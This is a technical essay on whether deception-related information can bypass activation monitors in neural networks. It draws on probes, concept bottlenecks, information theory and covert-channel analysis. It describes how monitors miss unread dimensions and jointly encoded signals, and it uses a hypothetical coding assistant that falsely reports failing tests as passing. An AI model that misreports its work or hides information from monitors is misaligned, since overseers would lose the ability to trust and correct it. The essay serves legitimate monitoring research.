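# Can information about a monitored concept bypass its supervised channel in a neural network?

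## Supervised concept channels and what counts as a bypass

An activation monitor reads a neural network's internal signals while the network runs and scores them for a named concept, such as deception or harmful intent. Developers build these monitors partly because a model's text alone can be uninformative. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. The denial is true for one model and a lie for the other, but a reader cannot tell which from the text.

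A monitor of this kind covers only part of the representation the network uses. People choose the concept, label examples of it, and train part of the network, or a small classifier attached to it, to match the labels. The part trained to match the labels is the supervised channel. The unsupervised channel, which many papers call a side channel or a residual, is everything else in the network's representation that can affect the output. If information about deception in the unsupervised channel affects the output, the monitor's score can stay low while the model deceives.

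Hollinsworth and colleagues define deception narrowly as knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that a model believes are false. They accept clear evidence in the conversation as grounds for attributing the belief. For example, suppose a coding assistant runs a test suite and the tool's report lists two failures. If the user asks whether the tests passed and the assistant answers "Yes", that answer is a knowing falsehood because the report is in the conversation. A misleading but true answer would fall outside the definition.

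### From text to activation vectors and logits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a learned list of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, that list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The list of numbers at one layer and one position is an activation vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at each layer as a sum:

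new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information between token positions. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Since layers add to the stream, the vector at any depth is the token's initial vector plus everything the earlier layers added. Just before the assistant answers the user's question, a single vector may mix traces of the grammar, the topic, the tool's report and the coming reply.

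After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the activation vector h with a stored vector W for each token in its vocabulary, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The sum is the token's logit, or output score, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. In the example, the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" therefore depends on h · (W_Yes − W_No). Any component of h along that difference shifts the answer toward "Yes" or "No", even if nobody has named it.

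### What a probe reads

The commonest activation monitor is a linear probe. Researchers collect transcripts that people or other models have labelled honest or deceptive, record the activation vectors, and fit a classifier to them while the language model itself stays fixed. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives the standard form:

probability of deception = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of h, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A cruder version skips the fitting and uses the average deceptive vector minus the average honest one as w. It raises an alarm when w · h passes a threshold.

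Both versions assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. The evidence supports this for some concepts and contradicts it for others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) adds that such a claim is well defined only for a particular model, layer, definition of the concept and set of test data. Even a good direction may be one of several for the same concept. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing is not necessarily the only way the model represents refusal. There is no obvious reason to expect deception to be different.

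A linear probe reduces the whole activation vector h to one number, w · h. Adding any vector v perpendicular to w does not change the probe's score, because w · v is zero. It can still change the logits, since v need not be perpendicular to W_Yes − W_No. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, the activation can change in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the score.

### Probe, strict bottleneck, and bottleneck with an unsupervised channel

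An attached probe reads the network's activations but is not used to compute the answer, so deleting it would leave every output unchanged. The whole activation vector remains an unlabelled route through which information about the concept can reach the output.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) took the opposite approach and forced the output through the labels. The first part of the model, g, maps an input x to a short list of concepts, and the second, f, maps those concepts to the prediction, so the output is f(g(x)). In one application, the input is a knee x-ray, the list has ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the output is a grade of arthritis from 0 to 3. Because f receives only the concepts, a radiologist can correct a wrong one and f will recompute the grade. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error from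 above 0.4 to about 0.3. A strict bottleneck like this has no separate unlabelled route. In the coding assistant, it would make each next word depend only on listed concepts such as "tests failed" and "knowing falsehood".

The concept list has to contain everything the task needs. The x-ray list more or less did, and the bottleneck was slightly more accurate than an unrestricted network. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when concepts are missing. They trained image classifiers on birds (the CUB dataset) and on animals (AwA2), first with the full concept lists and then with most of the concepts removed.

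| Task and number of labelled concepts | Strict bottleneck | Unrestricted network | Bottleneck plus unsupervised channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 69.6% | 68.6% | 71.8% |
| Birds, 22 concepts | 47.9% | 64.8% | 68.2% |
| Animals, 85 concepts | 92.3% | 92.9% | 92.8% |
| Animals, 9 concepts | 68.2% | 92.5% | 91.8% |

With full concept lists, the bottleneck barely reduced accuracy, but with only nine animal concepts it reduced accuracy by 24 percentage points. Better concept prediction would recover only part of this loss, because the nine concepts left out information the classifier needed. Even a linear classifier given the true values of all nine reached only 76.2% accuracy. Adding twenty unlabelled variables restored nearly all of the lost accuracy.

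That is the case for adding an unsupervised channel to a bottleneck, so that the output depends on both the labelled concepts c and a set of unlabelled activations u. The case is stronger for language, because nobody can list every concept that bears on the next word. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe this reasoning in earlier generative models. Their own language model, Steerling-8B, is built around a library of over 33,000 concepts and also keeps an unlabelled part.

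A model may rely on the unsupervised channel even when its concept set is complete. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, consider a task where the right answer is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the answer, but no linear output layer can compute it from them alone, so a model with such a layer also needs its unlabelled activations. Debot and Marra also describe an extreme case in which a single unlabelled neuron holds the answer. The output layer can then rely on that neuron alone, and the concept readings may all be correct but have no effect on the output. Koh and colleagues (2020) had earlier suggested a direct connection from input to output as a remedy for incomplete concept sets, but warned that the model might also use it to reason implicitly about a concept already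 in the set.

### Counting information in bits

These comparisons can be made in bits of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half of the assistant's replies about test results are lies. Before seeing any evidence, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about whether a reply is a lie, the same as for a fair coin toss. A monitor that is always right removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between monitor and deception is one bit. A monitor that guesses at random provides zero bits, and one that is right 89% of the time on both lies and honest replies provides about half a bit.

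Conditional mutual information measures what a further source adds once the first is known. Let the unsupervised channel hold a perfect copy of the fact that the reply is a lie. Taken alone, the channel carries one bit about deception in every case. What it adds to the monitor varies:

- With the perfect monitor, the copy adds zero bits.
- With the monitor that is right 89% of the time, it adds the missing half bit.
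- With a monitor stuck on "honest", it adds the whole bit.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) uses the same quantity to define completeness in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. A concept set is complete when the input adds close to zero bits about the correct answer once the true concept labels are known. He argues that real datasets seldom meet this condition, and that accurate models therefore need some information from outside the labels.

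### Presence and use

Even if the unsupervised channel contains many bits of information about the concept, the model may not use them. Information is present in a channel if researchers can decode it from there, typically with a fresh probe, which is a new classifier trained after the model is fixed. The model uses the information if changing it in that channel changes the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits amnesic probing with making this distinction explicit. In this technique, researchers erase the information that a probe found and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Early results showed that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the information matters to the task.

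Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied small transformers that learned to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could recover nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Erasing the depth directions from the stream did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the model's attention to the one bracket it had to match cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for blocking a random connection. In further tests, however, the erased directions did seem to play some part in steering attention, so a finding about use applies only to the place where the researchers intervened.

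Full language models show a similar gap. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model picked the wrong candidate answer. On one task, a probe recovered the right answer from the final layer's activation vector in 73.9% of these trials, 37 times the chance rate.

Tests of whether a model uses information can also mislead. An edit may miss some copies of the information, leaving the output unchanged and leading the researcher to wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it. The edit may also damage unrelated information, and the resulting change in output can be mistaken for evidence of use.

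### Bypass, and what resembles it

A bypass occurs when the output depends on a monitored concept through the unsupervised channel in a way that the supervised channel does not show. In the coding assistant example, the unsupervised channel would carry information about the lie that the deception score lacks, and changing that information would change the reply. The presence of such information in the unsupervised channel is not enough to count as a bypass, and neither is a low deception score.

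Most monitoring failures are simpler than a bypass. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports deception probes that flag honest responses and respond to spurious correlations in their training data. A false alarm about an honest "Yes" is a detection error, because no information has bypassed the monitor. A missed lie can be either a detection error or a bypass. If the deception score rose as it should but fell just short of an alarm threshold that was set too high, lowering the threshold fixes the problem. Lowering it does not fix a bypass, because the missing information is not in the score.

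Leakage occurs inside the labelled channel, when a representation contains information beyond its assigned label. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), this can happen when developers train a bottleneck end to end and let concepts take graded values, because the exact value of a concept score then has room for information about the answer as well as the concept. Even a strict bottleneck, which has no unlabelled route, can therefore leak. Researchers have devised scores for leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga also applies the word to unsupervised side channels, but the two problems need different remedies. Rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 leaves much less room for leakage in the labelled channel but does not affect the unsupervised one.

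Redundancy alone does not make the monitor fail. The unsupervised channel may hold a full copy of the fact that the assistant is lying, and the reply may even depend on that copy, but the alarm still goes off if the deception score shows the same fact. In the terms used above, the copy adds zero bits to the monitor. However, the monitor's reliability then depends on the two channels continuing to agree, and training that rewards changes to the representation could alter one without changing the other.

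For a concept like deception, the evidence therefore has to show whether the unsupervised channel holds information that the supervised channel lacks, and whether the output depends on that information. It also has to show whether either becomes more likely once training acts on the representation.

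## What mathematics permits and rules out

Information theory links these conditions, because the contents of the unsupervised channel limit how much information about the concept the output can contain beyond what is in the supervised channel.

### The bypass inequality

Write K for the supervised channel, R for the unsupervised channel, Y for the output and C for the monitored concept. Suppose the network computes Y from K and R and nothing else, apart from a random draw when it samples a token. Then:

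I(C; Y | K) ≤ I(C; R | K)

The left side is the number of bits about the concept that an observer who already knows K learns from the output, and the right side is the number the same observer learns from the unsupervised channel.

The proof starts from the fact that giving the observer R as well as Y cannot reduce what the observer learns:

I(C; Y | K) ≤ I(C; R, Y | K)

The chain rule for information then counts the two sources one after the other:

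I(C; R, Y | K) = I(C; R | K) + I(C; Y | K, R)

The last term is zero because Y depends only on K, R and a random draw that is independent of C. Removing that term leaves the inequality. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, use the same tools to follow a message through a network of computing units, mainly for use with brain recordings.

If R adds nothing about C once the observer knows K, the right side is zero and no bypass is possible. The deception score is right 89% of the time, so the output can reveal at most about half a bit more than the score does, even if R holds a perfect copy of the fact.

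The bound requires the concept to be settled before the network computes Y. If Y is the next token, for example, the concept can be whether the assistant has already knowingly told the user something false. But if the random choice of Y is what makes the reply false, Y carries information that is not in K and R, and the last term is no longer zero. The bound also applies only to the mix of conversations used to measure the information. K and R may disagree in an unusual conversation even if they agree in every ordinary one.

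The converse fails, because the model may ignore R. Suppose the deception score is stuck on "honest", R perfectly encodes whether the assistant has lied, and the later layers give R zero weight. Then the right side is one bit and the left side is zero. Real transformers also leave information unused. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which probes could locate the relevant information in a prompt, although the model did not use it in its final output.

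*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that a language model's activation vector at the last token determines the whole prompt, and that this remains true under training. The vector therefore determines any concept that depends only on the text, such as whether a reply contradicts a test report a few lines earlier. K and R together determine such a concept, so R contains all the information about it that K lacks. The right side is therefore zero, and the inequality rules out a bypass, only if the monitor is already perfect.

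That conclusion depends on counting all the information a reader with unlimited computing power could extract. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that, by this count, an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the plain text. The paper instead measures usable information, which is what the best reader of a chosen type, such as a linear probe, can extract. To estimate how much usable information R adds to K, a researcher trains one probe on K alone and another on K and R together, then subtracts the first result from the second.

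Probing R and K separately and comparing the scores can give the wrong answer. Hewitt and colleagues show this for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. With separate probes, ELMo's first contextual layer scored 0.20 bits above the word alone, and its second scored 0.16 bits above. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent loss between the two layers was information that the word supplied anyway.

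The error can also hide a leak. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied embeddings of chest x-rays, which are lists of numbers that a vision model computes from each image. The researchers used a form of concept erasure to remove the average difference between images with and without a chest tube, then trained classifiers to detect the tube. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a random image with a tube ranks above a random image without one. Guessing gives 0.5. The embeddings alone gave 0.80, and the diagnosis of a collapsed lung alone gave 0.89. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier using the embeddings still reached 0.77, so the embeddings contained information about the tube that the diagnosis did not. The first two scores alone could wrongly suggest that the embeddings add nothing to the diagnosis.

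### Unread dimensions

A linear probe misses any change perpendicular to its weights, and a monitor that reads k directions of a d-dimensional activation vector h misses any change perpendicular to all k. If the probes' weights form the rows of a matrix W, the monitor's scores are Wh, and adding any vector v with Wv = 0 to h leaves them unchanged. When the k directions are independent, these vectors form a space of d − k dimensions, which Lee and Kondor (2026) call the probe-invisible subspace in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. For example, a hundred independent probes on a vector with 4,096 entries leave 3,996 dimensions unread. Combining the hundred scores nonlinearly does not help, because the scores themselves do not change, and adding a near-duplicate of an existing probe helps very little.

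This count shows that there is room for a bypass, but not that one exists. The model's activation vectors may hardly vary along the unread dimensions. Any variation may be unrelated to the concept, or may repeat what the scores already show. Later layers may also not use it. Channel capacity measures how many bits the dimensions could carry, and whether training would put information there depends on the gradients.

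At the final layer, movement in the unread dimensions almost always affects the output, though not necessarily in a way that concerns the monitored concept. The vocabulary usually has far more than d tokens, and if their weight vectors span all d dimensions, movement in any direction changes at least one logit. The token probabilities stay the same only if all logits rise or fall equally.

Lee and Kondor tested how much information a set of real safety probes misses. They trained eight probes on one language model, for toxicity, sentiment and six categories of harm, and held out a ninth for privacy violations. Only about 1.4% of the ninth probe's direction lay in the space spanned by the other eight. They then transferred the ninth probe to a smaller model from the same family. Its AUROC was 0.95 with the full activation vectors and 0.68 with only the part of them in that space. The lower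 score is still above chance, and Lee and Kondor suggest that such concepts correlate with those in the set. The eight probes' scores can therefore carry some evidence about a concept even if its direction lies almost entirely outside the space they span.

### The two-bit example

Information about a concept can also be absent from every dimension taken alone and present in a combination of them. Let C and A be independent fair bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let B = A XOR C. This means that B equals A when C is 0 and differs from A when C is 1. The four cases are equally likely:

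| C | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

C is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of A, and the same holds for B. A and B therefore each have zero mutual information and zero covariance with C. For example, B and C are both 1 in one case out of four, so their average product is 1/4, which equals the product of their averages, 1/2 × 1/2. Yet A and B together determine C, because C is 1 exactly when they differ.

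Suppose first that both bits are in the unsupervised channel and the supervised channel holds nothing relevant. A covariance penalty is a training term that grows with the covariance between the channel's entries and the concept. Here the penalty is zero, so training does not change the network to reduce it.

A linear probe does no better. The average of (A, B) is (1/2, 1/2) whether C is 0 or 1. *LEACE* (2023) proves that equal averages are equivalent to zero covariance, and also to no linear predictor beating a constant guess under any convex loss, including the one normally used to fit probes. The fitted probe therefore gives a probability of 1/2 in all four cases. The theorem is about loss, so it doesn't rule out a linear alarm that is usually right. An alarm that sounds when A + B is at least 1 gets three of the four cases right, but standard fitting does not lead to it.

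A nonlinear probe that can multiply the two bits recovers C exactly, since C = A + B − 2AB. Lee and Kondor ran this test with the two bits mixed into a 64-dimensional vector. The linear probe scored 50.1%, which is chance, and a probe with products of pairs of coordinates scored 100%. They also tested parity patterns of order two to eight. A probe succeeded when its polynomial degree matched the order of the pattern and failed when its degree was one lower.

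If A moves into the supervised channel and B stays in the unsupervised one, no probe on the unsupervised channel alone can find C, however powerful it is, because B by itself contains no information about C. But I(C; R | K) is one bit, since anyone who knows A can work out C from B. The bypass inequality therefore allows the output to depend on C in a way that neither channel shows separately.

| Test | Both bits unsupervised | A supervised, B unsupervised |
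|---|---|---|
| Covariance of each bit with C | Zero | Zero |
| Linear probe on the unsupervised channel | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Nonlinear probe on the unsupervised channel | Recovers C | Finds nothing |
| Linear probe on both channels | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Nonlinear probe on both channels | Recovers C | Recovers C |

C is stored in the two signals jointly, not in B alone, even though B is the bit computed from C. Venkatesh and colleagues note that the two signals have identical statistics. Each is a random bit independent of the message, which can be recovered only by combining them. Duplicate signals make the search harder, because adding a signal to all the others reveals nothing new if its copy is already among them. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore test each signal with every possible subset of the others, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional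 signal.

A linear output layer can use information arranged in this way when it chooses among many outputs, as a language model does with tokens. The output layer in Debot and Marra's example could not, because a single linear score cannot compute XOR. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) assign one output to each of the four combinations of A and B. The output with the highest logit identifies the combination, and therefore C. They also prove that, within a simplified family of models, such a leak is impossible when there are only two outputs.

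The four-output case also shows a limit on what a conditional probe can establish. The bypass inequality holds for mutual information, but not necessarily for usable information. R may add nothing about C that a linear probe can use, and the model's choice of token may still reveal C completely.

### Reading a complete cut

A more hopeful result concerns monitors that read everything. In a network of computing units, a set of signals is a complete cut if every route from the input to the output passes through it. All the information about the input that reaches the output must cross this cut. Venkatesh and colleagues prove a version of this for the signals at a single time step. If those signals, taken together, contain no information about the message, no later signal can contain any.

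A sufficiently capable reader of a complete cut can therefore recover everything the output depends on. For example, it could contain a copy of the network's remaining layers and compute the same output probabilities. In the bypass inequality, K now includes every activation in the cut and R is empty, so the right side is zero.

In a transformer, the activation vector at one layer and one position is usually not a complete cut, because attention in later layers can fetch information directly from earlier positions. For the next token, a complete cut between two layers consists of the residual stream at every position so far, or about eight million numbers for a 2,000-token conversation with 4,096 entries per vector. A monitor could instead read the current position's vector together with everything that later attention layers will fetch from earlier positions. Reading only an MLP's output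 is not enough, because the residual stream also carries information past the MLP.

The next token's logits depend only on the last layer's output vector at the current position, so any information that affects that token must pass through this vector. Information can still reach later tokens without passing through it, because they also draw on the intermediate layers at that position. Each new token also adds a position for the monitor to read.

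Taken literally, the result about recovering prompts makes a complete cut unnecessary, because a reader with unlimited computing power could reconstruct the whole prompt from a single vector, rerun the model and inspect any part of the computation. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies an easier version of this task, in which the vectors at all positions are available. It notes that there is only one correct answer and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently. A complete cut is still useful to a reader with limited computing power, because it contains the information in the form that the later layers will use. But the theorem does not show how to train such a reader or which human concepts it should report.

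### What probe results prove

If a probe on a given layer and position predicts a concept accurately on new examples, information that correlates with the concept is present there. This does not show that the model uses that information, or even that it learned to represent the concept. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed pairs of numbers through networks with random, untrained weights and fitted linear probes to recover the pairs. With about 100 units, these probes were nearly as accurate as probes on a network trained for the task.

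Kutluozen and colleagues then reversed the test and measured how much of the variation in the network's activations the two numbers could explain. With 1,024 units, they explained 99% of it in a network trained with a penalty on large weights and about 20% in an untrained one. A linear probe can therefore be almost perfect even when most of the variation lies in directions it does not use.

Negative results are harder to interpret. If a linear probe fails, the average activation vectors with and without the concept may be nearly equal, but other methods may still find the concept easily. For 85 pairs of attributes and four vision models, He and colleagues removed such differences in averages from embeddings of celebrity photographs. On new photographs, linear classifiers reached average AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.55, while nonlinear ones reached 0.86 to 0.90.

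There is reason to expect linear probes to work better on language models. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) point out in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that attention moves information between positions through linear maps, and that the output layer is also linear. They prove that any feature the model reads through such a map must lie in the same subspace in every context. But the theorem covers only features that a linear map can decode, so it cannot show that a model uses only such features. The MLPs between the attention steps are nonlinear and can read features stored in other ways.

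Saurez and colleagues provide a counterexample themselves. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activation vectors reached about 20%. The model was using information that the linear probe could not read. In some training runs the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded.

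Sometimes a probe fails because the researchers chose the wrong label. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes predicted whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A deception probe could likewise fail because the model distinguishes its statements differently from the way the labels do.

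A failed probe can rule out a model's use of a concept only if the family of probes is expressive enough relative to the model, a demanding condition that *LEACE* explains. A probe on the final layer only has to be as expressive as a single output layer. A probe halfway up a language model would have to be able to extract anything that the remaining half of the network can, and its training would have to find the right computation from the available labelled examples.

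## What covert-channel analysis adds

A model may use a concept even when a probe fails to detect it, so a defender also needs a way to search for routes the information could take without first decoding it. Covert-channel analysis, developed in computer security for programs that handle secrets, is one such method. The analyst lists what two parts of a system share, then works out how much information could pass between them through each shared item.

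### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program needs the data to do its job, but the customer wants to be sure that it passes none of the data to the program's owner. A leak is harder to detect than a wrong answer because it generally leaves no evidence.

A program that is blocked from accessing other people's files and messages can still leak data. It could encode data in the bill sent to its owner. It could hold a file open or release it, and a second program that tries to open the same file would learn one bit from each attempt. It could also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program on the machine could read the pattern from changes in speed. This signal is noisy, but Lampson points out that with a suitable code, any nonzero effect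 is enough to get a message through.

Lampson used the term "covert channels" only for "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine. He classed shared files and file locks as storage channels, and the bill for a service as a legitimate channel. Later writers widened the term. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) includes file locks, because people do not normally think of a lock as a container for data. *Multics Technical Bulletin* 696, written for an early secure operating system, describes covert channels as using information that processes can write and read but that has no access label. This description is the closest to the case of a monitored network.

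The simplest remedy is to isolate the confined program completely by forbidding it to call any other program. Lampson thought this impractical, since even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. The alternative is to list and block every channel, but he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity. A less demanding option, for a customer who can tolerate some leakage, is to limit the capacity of the covert channels.

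### Listing what is shared

Kemmerer's method organises the search as a table, the shared resource matrix. Each row is an attribute that more than one process can use, such as whether a file is locked. Each column is an operation the system offers, such as locking a file. The analyst writes R in a cell if the operation reads the attribute and M if the operation modifies it. An attribute may be a channel if its row contains both letters.

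The next step adds indirect reads. Suppose logging in reads the password file and updates a list of active users, and a second operation reads that list. The second operation never opens the password file, but the list might reveal something about the file. The analyst therefore adds an R for the password file in the second operation's column and repeats the step until no new entries appear.

A storage channel requires that both processes have access to the same attribute, that the sender can change it, that the receiver can detect the change, and that the two have some way to start and stay synchronized. The table is enough to check the first three conditions. According to Kemmerer, finding a workable scenario for the fourth takes imagination and insight into the system.

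A covert-channel analysis is only as good as its description of the system. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, compares a table based on a Unix system's reference manuals with an automated analysis of its source code. The table omitted about half of the relevant operations for one shared variable and a third for another. False alarms are also common. When analysts traced information flows through the specification of SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, they could not clear 68 flows, but only 14 of these led to covert channels.

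### Measuring a channel and dealing with it

The analyst next estimates each channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information without error. In one of Gligor's examples, a process with access to secret files either leaves a file in a directory or removes it, and a process without that access then tries to delete the directory. In Unix the deletion fails if the directory is not empty, so the outcome reveals one bit. Millen (1987) observes that error messages denying access to an object are themselves a source of information. On an IBM personal computer of the period, the directory channel had a capacity of about half a bit per second, and a channel that used the system's table of open files had a capacity of about 48 bits per second. Both figures assume that no other program is running and that the sender and receiver lose no time synchronizing, because the aim is to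 find the maximum.

The defender can then close the channel, limit it or audit it. Closing it often means giving each security level its own share of the resource, which wastes whatever a level leaves idle. Limiting it means adding delays or noise, which sometimes has almost no drawback. For example, many systems number new processes consecutively, so one process can detect whether another has just started a new one. Random numbering removes most of that signal.

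In other cases, noise that hides the signal also disrupts ordinary work. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) analyses a database that accepts an update only if every user agrees, which lets a user with access to secret data signal by vetoing. Random vetoes would obscure the signal, but they would also block legitimate updates. With 15 users, raising each user's chance of a veto from 10% to 30% increases the average number of attempts needed for a successful update from about 5 to about 210.

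Auditing leaves the channel open and records its use. An auditor may not be able to tell covert use from ordinary use in the records, and cannot read a message that the sender encrypted first.

### Noninterference and the move to capacity limits

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, set a stricter standard. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group sees. For two processes X and Y, Gligor writes the condition as:

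Y(w) = Y(w/X)

Here w is any sequence of inputs that ends with one from Y, w/X is the same sequence without X's inputs, and Y(w) is the output Y receives at the end. Y(w) and Y(w/X) must match for every w, so one exception breaks the condition.

In a monitored network, the strictest version would require that changes to the unsupervised channel alone never affect the output. A strict concept bottleneck meets this standard but loses accuracy when its concept set is incomplete. A more useful version would let the unsupervised channel affect the output, but only in ways that do not depend on the monitored concept. Even this version is stricter than requiring a zero in the bypass inequality, because it would have to hold in every possible conversation, not only in those measured.

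Operating systems rarely met the standard. Gligor reports that checking a large system against it by hand could be impractical and that no automated tools could handle a system of that size. Some sharing is unavoidable, because processes on the same machine compete for the processor and memory. Moskowitz and Kang add that the need for reliability creates channels, because a process that sends data to a more secret part of the system needs an acknowledgement that the data arrived, and the timing of the acknowledgement can carry information back. They conclude that practical high-assurance systems cannot eliminate covert channels completely. The standard may also be stricter than security requires. Lecture slides from Purdue University give the example of a stream cipher, whose output changes with the secret message but is unreadable without the key.

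In practice, evaluators therefore worked with limits on capacity. The US figures come from *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the Defense Department's 1985 standard for secure computers. It classes a capacity above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It treats channels below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings, and says the system should, where possible, be able to audit any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits per second. Gligor's 1993 guide keeps the two lower figures but is stricter, recommending that developers eliminate channels above 0.1 bits per second wherever possible. It also says that no specific policy justifies either number. Millen recalls in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that the figures were only guidelines.

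Gligor argues that the right limit depends on what the system protects. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would take about 200 seconds to leak one satellite image. If the system holds 10,000 such images, an hour of leakage would expose less than 0.2% of them, and an audit would probably detect the leak. By contrast, a channel of 0.1 bits per second can leak a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. If each key stays in use for eight hours, Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

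### The matrix for a monitored network

A defender can draw up Kemmerer's table for a transformer with a probe attached partway through. The layers before the probe are the senders, the layers after it are the receivers, and the unlabelled dimensions are the main shared resource.

| Shared resource | Layers before the probe | Layers after the probe | Output layer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction that the probe reads | R, M | R, M | R | R |
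| Unlabelled dimensions | R, M | R, M | R | – |
| Attention data stored at earlier positions | R, M | R, M | – | – |

A row needs checking if it has a sender and a receiver but no R in the probe's column. The stored attention data is easy to overlook because it lies outside the current activation vector.

Kemmerer's four conditions hold almost automatically in this architecture. All layers share the residual stream and run in a fixed order, so sender and receiver need no separate synchronization. The table therefore identifies possible routes but not which of several thousand dimensions matter. In an operating system, the analyst looks for a scenario in which two processes could exploit the channel. The equivalent in a network is to test experimentally whether the model uses the information in the unlabelled dimensions.

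The probe's column should include only direct reads, so the step that adds indirect reads should skip it. The probe reads a direction that earlier layers wrote after reading the unlabelled dimensions, so the step would add an R for those dimensions under the probe, as if the probe covered them. Overestimating flows is cautious when looking for leaks, but it overstates a monitor's coverage.

### Where the analogy fails

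According to Kemmerer, a storage or timing channel requires collusion between a party that has access to the information and one that does not. The first party may be a malicious program acting without its user's knowledge, but somebody still designed the code. A network can acquire a covert channel without anyone designing it, because training adjusts the writing layers and the reading layers together to reduce the same error. If a pattern in the unlabelled dimensions helps later layers predict the next token, training can strengthen both the pattern and the weights that read it.

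This undermines one of the usual reasons security analysts discount a channel. Gligor considers channels based on processor scheduling less of a threat because an attacker has little control over the schedule and background programs add noise. In a neural network, a code that no engineer would think of can still develop if it reduces the training error. Further training may also move the information to other dimensions, whereas an operating system's channels stay much the same until someone changes the software or hardware. An analysis of a network therefore applies only to the version that the defender examined.

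An operating system's policy may forbid two processes from communicating at all, so any message between them is a violation. But the layers of a network have to communicate, and developers keep the unlabelled dimensions for that purpose. In his retrospective, Millen distinguishes covert channels from information hiding, where two parties may discuss certain subjects and one slips in something else. A bypass resembles information hiding, or the data encoded in Lampson's bill, more than a covert channel in Lampson's original sense. An auditor therefore cannot treat all activity in the unlabelled dimensions as suspicious, and has to separate the monitored concept from everything the model legitimately needs there.

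### How much the unlabelled dimensions could carry

Capacity estimates do carry over to networks, with some added assumptions. Moskowitz and Kang quote Claude Shannon's formula for a continuous signal with bandwidth W, power P and noise power N:

C = W · log2(1 + P/N) bits per second

Such a signal is equivalent to 2W independent samples per second, so each sample carries at most ½ · log2(1 + SNR) bits, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio P/N. Suppose that an activation vector has 4,000 unlabelled dimensions, that each counts as one sample, and that the signal in each has only a hundredth of the power of the noise:

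½ · log2(1.01) ≈ 0.00718 bits per dimension

4,000 × 0.00718 ≈ 28.7 bits per token position

"Deceptive or not" needs one bit, and about 140 of these dimensions would have enough capacity for it.

One bit can get through reliably in a single use of this channel, although a capacity of 28.7 bits doesn't guarantee that, because Shannon's result concerns long messages. A power ratio of 0.01 means that the signal shifts each dimension up or down by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. A reader who sees only one dimension would guess the bit correctly about 54% of the time. Adding up all 4,000 dimensions with the right signs gives a total signal of 400 and noise with a standard deviation of about 63, both measured in units of the noise's standard deviation in one dimension. Using that sum, the reader would make fewer than one error in a billion.

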